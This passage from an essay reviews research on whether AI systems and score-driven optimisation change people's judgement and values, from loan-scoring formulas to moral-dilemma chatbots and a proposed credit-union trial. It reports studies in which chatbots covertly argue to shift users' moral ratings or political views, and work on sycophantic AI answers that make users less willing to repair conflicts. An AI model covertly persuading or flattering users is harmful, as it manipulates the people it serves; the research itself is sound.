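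Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, this one doesn't depend on machines deciding badly, so it would apply even to a program that lent money more fairly than any person. It also applies to imitation, because a loan officer who adds up points by hand isn't practising judgement either.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe tell a story that defenders of this view find significant. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him eleven months and let him out to work during the day, although the minimum sentence was two years. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, Forer imposed it and then resigned. The story shows what a person may lose when a rule replaces her judgement, but it isn't a case of deskilling, since Forer could judge as well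 as before and resigned because the law wouldn't let her do so.

The argument also holds only if the damage spreads. If the loan officer becomes worse only at assessing loans, and a program now assesses them well, she may have lost little. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cite research in which professionals lost knowledge or confidence after relying on decision aids. But they stress that such a loss can be limited to one area of life, and they accept that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if she writes better code with an AI's help.

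They think losing control over one's values is much more serious, partly because it is harder to notice. They suggest that people can judge a change in their values only if they can become aware of it. A loan officer who has grown stricter by picking up the program's standards without noticing, for example, won't ask herself whether she agrees with the change.

Nobody can tell without evidence whether less practice at lending would make her worse at something like settling a quarrel between her children. She might even get better at it if the program let her go home earlier. Organisations can also arrange work so that people keep practising. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of having them check a machine's answers. For example, a radiologist and a program can each examine the same scan independently, and the hospital can follow up if either finds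 something.

### The case for explicit objectives

Unaided judgement is often bad. People favour those who resemble them, and they are inconsistent, as Keswani and colleagues found when they asked people to choose repeatedly between kidney patients. The freedom that let Forer keep a family together would also let another judge be lenient only with defendants who remind him of his son. A fixed minimum sentence prevents both kinds of leniency. If favouritism is much more common than wisdom, the rule may do more good than harm, even by the standards of people who admire Forer.

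An explicit objective also exposes values to criticism. Suppose the credit union ranks applicants by this formula, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.9 × chance of repayment + 0.1 × benefit to the town

One applicant wants to open the only grocery shop in a poor district. Her chance of repayment is 0.7 and the benefit to the town is 1, so with weights of 0.9 on repayment and 0.1 on benefit, she scores 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.73. Another wants to buy a sports car. His chance of repayment is 0.9 and the benefit is 0, so he scores 0.81 and gets the loan. A member of the credit union who sees the formula can object that it gives too little weight to the town. If the weights were 0.7 on repayment and 0.3 on benefit, the shop would score 0.79 and the car 0.63.

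A loan officer who decided by feel might have used the first set of weights for years without anyone, including her, knowing. The formula may also leave out something important, such as whether the applicant understands the terms of the loan. But other people can notice what a written formula omits more easily than they can notice what she never considered.

Two researchers at Kozminski University in Warsaw have argued about whether this advantage is real. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, a 2026 paper, claims that AI often makes organisations less rational even while it improves their predictions. On this view, a rational organisation has to notice when its usual categories don't fit and ask whether its objective is worth pursuing. Jemielniak describes four ways in which AI weakens these abilities:

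- Organisations optimise something measurable that stands in for their real goal.
- Staff defer to the program's recommendation, even when they have evidence against it.
- The data leave out whatever is unusual about a case. A homeless person may lose benefits, for example, because a form requires an address.
- Precise answers discourage people from asking whether the target is the right one.

One of Jemielniak's main examples is a widely used American healthcare program that selected patients for extra care. It measured how much care patients needed by how much their care cost. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs.

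In a published response, *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska accepts that all four problems are real but objects that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human organisations. People suppressed awkward questions long before they had AI. Przegalinska cites research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that describes how an organisation's routines can stop its members from recognising that something is going wrong. In another study, people with no training predicted whether offenders would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a program made for that purpose. Przegalinska also argues that examples of failed systems show only that those systems needed better design. On this view, the healthcare case is a reason to choose a better measure of need.

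The sharpest disagreement is about whether people can challenge a formal system. Przegalinska cites legal and technical scholars who think people can, because they can examine its logic. Jemielniak anticipates this view and answers that a score looks like a measurement, which people are much less willing to dispute than an argument.

The healthcare case gives some support to both. Researchers could expose the bias by comparing the program's scores with how ill the patients were, which would have been far harder with the unrecorded impressions of thousands of doctors. But the program was already in wide use by then. Robodebt's rule was so simple that anyone could criticise it in a sentence, but this did little to help someone who had to find seven-year-old payslips. An explicit objective helps critics who can find out what it is and have the power to get it changed. Przegalinska is right,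 though, that a general claim about AI and rationality needs a comparison with how organisations decide without AI, and Jemielniak doesn't provide one.

### Using a score without being captured by it

Nguyen grants that scores are harmless when people use them as stand-ins for their real values and keep reflecting on whether and how to use them. Somebody who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may aim for a step count for a few months, then keep, change or drop the target depending on whether they feel better. An aspiring immigration lawyer may look up law school rankings because a famous school would give her more influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better.

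The woman with the watch could do the same. Suppose each floor does her one unit of good until her knee starts to hurt at thirty-four, and each floor after that does three units of harm. Climbing on to forty would add six floors to her count but do eighteen units of harm. If she stops at thirty-four and lowers her target, she keeps the thirty-four units of good the target helped her get.

So the danger comes from treating the objective as settled, not from optimising itself. The robot in an assistance game also maximises a reward, but it is unsure what the human wants, so it has a reason to watch and ask. A person can likewise treat a score as a rough guess at what matters, which may need correcting.

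How reassuring this is depends on how often people stay in control. Nguyen has heard from many people who put on a step counter for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. A captured person may even do the review and get the wrong answer. If she now judges her health by the number of floors, she will take a year of high counts as proof that the target is working. She can still learn of her mistake from a sore knee, because it hurts whatever the watch shows. John and Shelley had no such warning about the dinners they cancelled, unless their friend complained.

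## Is there evidence that machines change how people judge?

Psychologists have started to test whether contact with AI changes people, but their experiments don't all measure the same kind of change. Suppose the loan officer at the credit union applies for a new job, and a program will read her application. She may describe herself as more analytical than she thinks she is, which changes only her *presentation*. After a year of seeing a program's loan recommendations, she may rate applicants differently even when the program is switched off. This changes her *judgement* of particular cases. Or she may come to care less about helping local people at work, at home and when she votes. Only this would be a change in *values*, which apply across many situations.

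If people have only changed how they present their views, the change should disappear when they have no audience. If their judgement has changed, the change should persist without an audience, but it may be limited to one type of question. If their values have changed, the change should also affect questions they never discussed with the machine, and it should still be there months later.

### What people tell an AI assessor

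The largest set of experiments concerns people who expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would have either an AI or a person assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is between what psychologists usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

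People also presented themselves as more analytical to an algorithm when their answers had consequences. In a later study, 1,789 people ranked eight traits, four of them analytical, by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the analytical traits add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person.

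Another study included people who expected no assessment. They rated how analytical their approach was at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. At least four days later, participants described themselves again, some to a different kind of assessor. Those who moved from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical than before. This looks like a change in how people presented themselves, because it went away when a human replaced the AI.

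Two more studies, with over 2,300 people each, support the same conclusion. When participants first wrote about why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, they ranked the traits much as people did for a human assessor. When they wrote about why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people did for a human. Someone who had adopted a machine's way of thinking would be unlikely to drop it after such a short exercise.

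Klesse told Rotterdam School of Management (2025) that candidates assessed by AI present "a skewed picture of who they really are". The results fit this description much better than de Bellis's statement, in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "our humanity is lost" when people adapt to AI. The experiments don't show such a loss. A skewed picture can still do harm. If an employer had required a score above 6 for being analytical, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. People facing an AI also described themselves as giving less weight to ethical and social considerations, although this result was exploratory.

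### Picking up a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that machines did change how people judged in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time, because exaggerating the bias helped it predict answers that were otherwise very noisy.

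Another 50 people then did the task with this network. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 rounds with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers about the same faces, so they were not just copying it.

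People with human partners showed no such rise. But those partners were less biased than the network, so this comparison alone doesn't show that people learn more readily from machines. Glickman and Sharot therefore switched the labels. People paired with the network who believed it was a person ended at 55.3%, well short of 61.4%. People paired with humans who believed they were an AI ended at 54.6%. So participants learned the bias partly because the network was more biased, and partly because they thought they were dealing with an AI.

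An accurate machine improved people's judgement in the same way. In one task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an accurate algorithm. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

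These questions have right answers, so the experiments show changed judgement, not changed values. A further experiment, with 100 people, came closer to testing a social attitude. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing images of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. White men made up 85% of the people in those images. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% after, with no rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. This is still a belief about who does the job, not who should do it. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

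Good judgement also involves deciding whether one knows enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When people had access to that advice, they almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people with AI more careful, but they still declined much less often than people without it. This effect would worry Weizenbaum more than a bias about sad faces, because someone who never thinks "I don't know" has no reason to stop and consider the case.

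### Discussing right and wrong with a chatbot

Two experiments from 2026 bear more directly on values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person. The other was utilitarian and argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall. The 124 participants in the first study answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and answered it again. Two weeks after that, they answered all 20 alone again.

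In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the act would do more good, and R₂ the share when it would not. The method then calculates

utilitarian inclination: U = R₂ − R₁

rule-based inclination: D = R₁ / (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects nine harmful acts out of ten when they would do little good, but only four out of ten when they would do a lot. Then U, which measures how far the consequences affect her answers, is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. D, which measures how often she rejects harm when the consequences don't decide the matter, is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

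Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for one session. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles, but the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time. They may have remembered particular arguments, or their own earlier answers, without changing the standards they would apply elsewhere.

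A second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that had no chatbot and confirmed the immediate shifts. The researchers also asked participants about 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. A change that carried over to those policies would be much better evidence of changed values. According to the researchers' analysis, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, while the utilitarian chatbot had no clear effect of this kind on any of them.

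That result is less secure than it looks, because the estimate combines the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the link between those inclinations and their views on policy. The researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, and people who are strict about rules may dislike new policies for other reasons. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

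In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), fifty-three people rated the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Forty-seven of them returned about two weeks later.

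| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Had a neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

When people rate something twice, they tend to lower unusually high ratings and raise unusually low ones, even if nobody argues with them. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would drift anyway, and the neutral cases started near the middle, where ratings drift less. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. They also found no consistent change in how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Despite the paper's title, its results are best described as changed judgements about a few acts that people had discussed.

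Group discussion may weaken machines' effects on how people judge. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), 217 students discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three, some with an AI teammate. The AI changed which arguments came up and how well students supported them, but the students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

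People rarely discuss moral dilemmas with a chatbot, so an effect found in a laboratory may hardly occur in ordinary life. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and paid people to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups. Over the next eight weeks, some users had a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

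Among the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt discussion of it. But even among people who did get an argument, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose chats offered more openings to raise the subject shifted no further than the rest. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. The covert messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income,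 compared with 212 in the open conversation.

An opinion about one policy is a judgement, so this experiment doesn't directly test values, but it does show that laboratory results can greatly overstate what happens in ordinary use. In the study by Velez and colleagues, however, a political topic had to come up in conversation with the chatbot first, whereas people who regularly ask a chatbot for advice about quarrels or duties raise the moral question themselves, as the participants in the dilemma experiments did.

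Some effects on opinion may also be changes in confidence. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen some people's political views and weaken other people's. The conversations made people less sure of their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that they made people surer. Being less sure could mean that someone is judging more carefully, or that they have stopped trusting their own judgement.

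### AI at work

Several studies report that people who use AI at work become more inclined to see morality as relative rather than absolute (moral relativism). *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which employees agreed more with relativism after using AI for a consulting task. It also describes a survey by Zhao, He and Guan (2026), who questioned employees three times. Those who used AI more were more relativist, and more relativist employees tended to engage in more misconduct at work and judge other people's misconduct more leniently.

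In *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, He, Ni and colleagues report a similar pattern among managers, using experiments and field data from the United States and China. They explain in the Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Efficiency* that managers of both people and AI have to reconcile fairness and empathy towards people with efficiency and accuracy for AI. Switching between the two may lead managers to see moral rules as dependent on context, and then to behave worse.

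This is the closest to direct evidence that working with machines changes people's values, but it has limitations. A manager can believe in moral relativism and still refuse to lie to a customer. People who are already relaxed about rules may also take up AI sooner, and a survey can't fully rule that out. Guohua He and Puchu Zhao worked on both the survey and the study of managers, so the finding still needs independent confirmation.

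How an AI talks to people may matter more than whether they use one. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Flattering answers could make users less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it, and could increase their trust in the AI. People judged their own conduct differently because the AI took their side, which has little to do with optimisation.

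Most evidence of lost skill concerns technical skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The review of entrepreneurship also cites a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which people who delegated heavily to AI learned less than those who used it to understand the task.

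There is no comparable evidence for moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual and narrative reviews. The argument that people lose practical judgement without practice may be right, but hardly anyone has tested it.

### Does calculating make people selfish?

Long before chatbots existed, researchers asked a related question about economics students, who spend years learning to model people as maximisers. In a 1993 study, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Economics students betrayed their partners about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students.

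One objection is that selfish people may choose to study economics. Frank and colleagues pointed out that other students became more cooperative as they approached graduation, while economics students did not, but they compared different students rather than following the same ones. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier later used records of voluntary donations by students at the University of Zurich and found that studying economics did not make students less generous. They attributed the differences between subjects to who had enrolled. More recently, Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after four economics courses, compared them with students who weren't taking any, and found no discernible effect on selfishness. A few months of lectures may be too little to change anyone, but the better-designed studies give little support to the idea that studying economics makes people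 more selfish.

Experiments on a *calculative mindset* measure effects over minutes instead of years. Long Wang, Chen-Bo Zhong and Keith Murnighan (2014) gave some people a task that required calculation and others a similar task that did not. Afterwards, those who had calculated kept more money for themselves when dividing it with a stranger and lied more for their own benefit in a bargaining game. Goldsmith, Roux and Ma (2018) report that people in a maximising mindset are more likely to act immorally.

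If these effects are real, they are directly relevant to the worry about imitating machines, because the people did the calculating themselves. But the experiments measure what people do a few minutes after a task, so they can't show a lasting change in values. They also need to be repeated with large samples, because some similar findings have failed to replicate. One earlier experiment found that a picture of money made people more supportive of the existing social system, but the Many Labs project repeated it in 2014 with over 6,000 people and found no effect.

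The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they see themselves do, especially when they have no strong feelings to go by. If this *self-perception theory* is right, repeated acts could have lasting effects. An applicant who describes herself as analytical to one AI after another might eventually believe it. Something like this could also explain why people who had trained an AI in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues kept rejecting unfair offers afterwards.

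A large replication gives this idea partial support. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Those who argued against their own view moved further towards the position they defended than people who wrote on a neutral subject did. But it made no difference whether they had felt free to refuse. Bem's theory predicts that it should, because an act that somebody else demanded is weak evidence of one's own attitudes. The writers may instead have convinced themselves by thinking of good arguments.

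### People object to maximising

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found strong objections to maximising. Their participants read about a health insurer's decisions and rated how likely they would be to switch to another company, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The average was 1.81 when an algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 when it decided which prescriptions to cover. If contact with optimising machines were making people think like them, we might expect people to find maximising more acceptable.

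Their last study, with 1,605 participants, used the decision about prescriptions to test whether people objected to machines or to maximising. Some participants also read that the company would train the decision-maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes" by weighing only measurable costs and benefits.

| Who decides | No such training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
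| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training made much more difference for the employee than for the algorithm, probably because people already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. So people also object when humans maximise, though less than when an algorithm does.

This shows that people can recognise and dislike a purely calculating decision, at least when an insurer makes it about their medicine, but not that they avoid making such decisions themselves. Someone who dislikes the insurer's decision might still cancel dinner to reach a step count. The participants were also imagining what they would do, and real customers may not bother to switch. Still, the dislike gives employees a reason not to imitate machines when customers can see how they decide. Repeating the survey every few years would be a cheap way to find out whether people are becoming more tolerant of maximising.

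### What a long-term test would need

The longest of these AI experiments lasted eight weeks, and the experiments on moral dilemmas followed people for two weeks after a single session. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, notes that most earlier work also used short encounters and dilemmas with only two answers. A test of the larger worry would have to run for a year or more and separate the effects of handing decisions to a machine, imitating it and working towards a score.

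A federation of credit unions could run one. It would randomly assign whole branches, since colleagues influence each other, to one of four arrangements:

- Loan officers decide for themselves, as before.
- A program decides, and the officers sign the letters.
- The officers decide by adding up points from a fixed list.
- The officers decide for themselves but earn a bonus for low default rates.

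All the officers would take a test before the trial, after a year, and six months after every branch had gone back to the old arrangement. Each time, they would assess unfamiliar loan applications in private, without a program, a list or a bonus. They would also make decisions unrelated to lending, such as dividing real money between charities or settling a dispute between neighbours. If officers who had handed over their decisions got worse only at loans, they would have lost a skill. If those who had added up points also began to ignore whatever they couldn't count when dividing the charity money, and still did so at the last test, that would be good evidence that their values had changed.

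The researchers would also need a way to tell whether an officer's judgement had improved or worsened, because her decisions might change for a good reason, such as no longer favouring her friends. Experienced lenders and borrowers could rate the officers' reasons without knowing which branch each officer worked in.

The trial would have to be large. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is roughly

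n = 16 / d²

The trial would need 64 people per group to detect a medium effect of 0.5, 400 for a small effect of 0.2, and about 14,000 for an effect as small as the covert chatbot's. It would need fewer if everyone were measured beforehand, and more if whole branches were assigned to groups together. Over a year, many officers in every group would also be asking chatbots for advice at home, so the trial could measure only the added effect of the arrangement at work.
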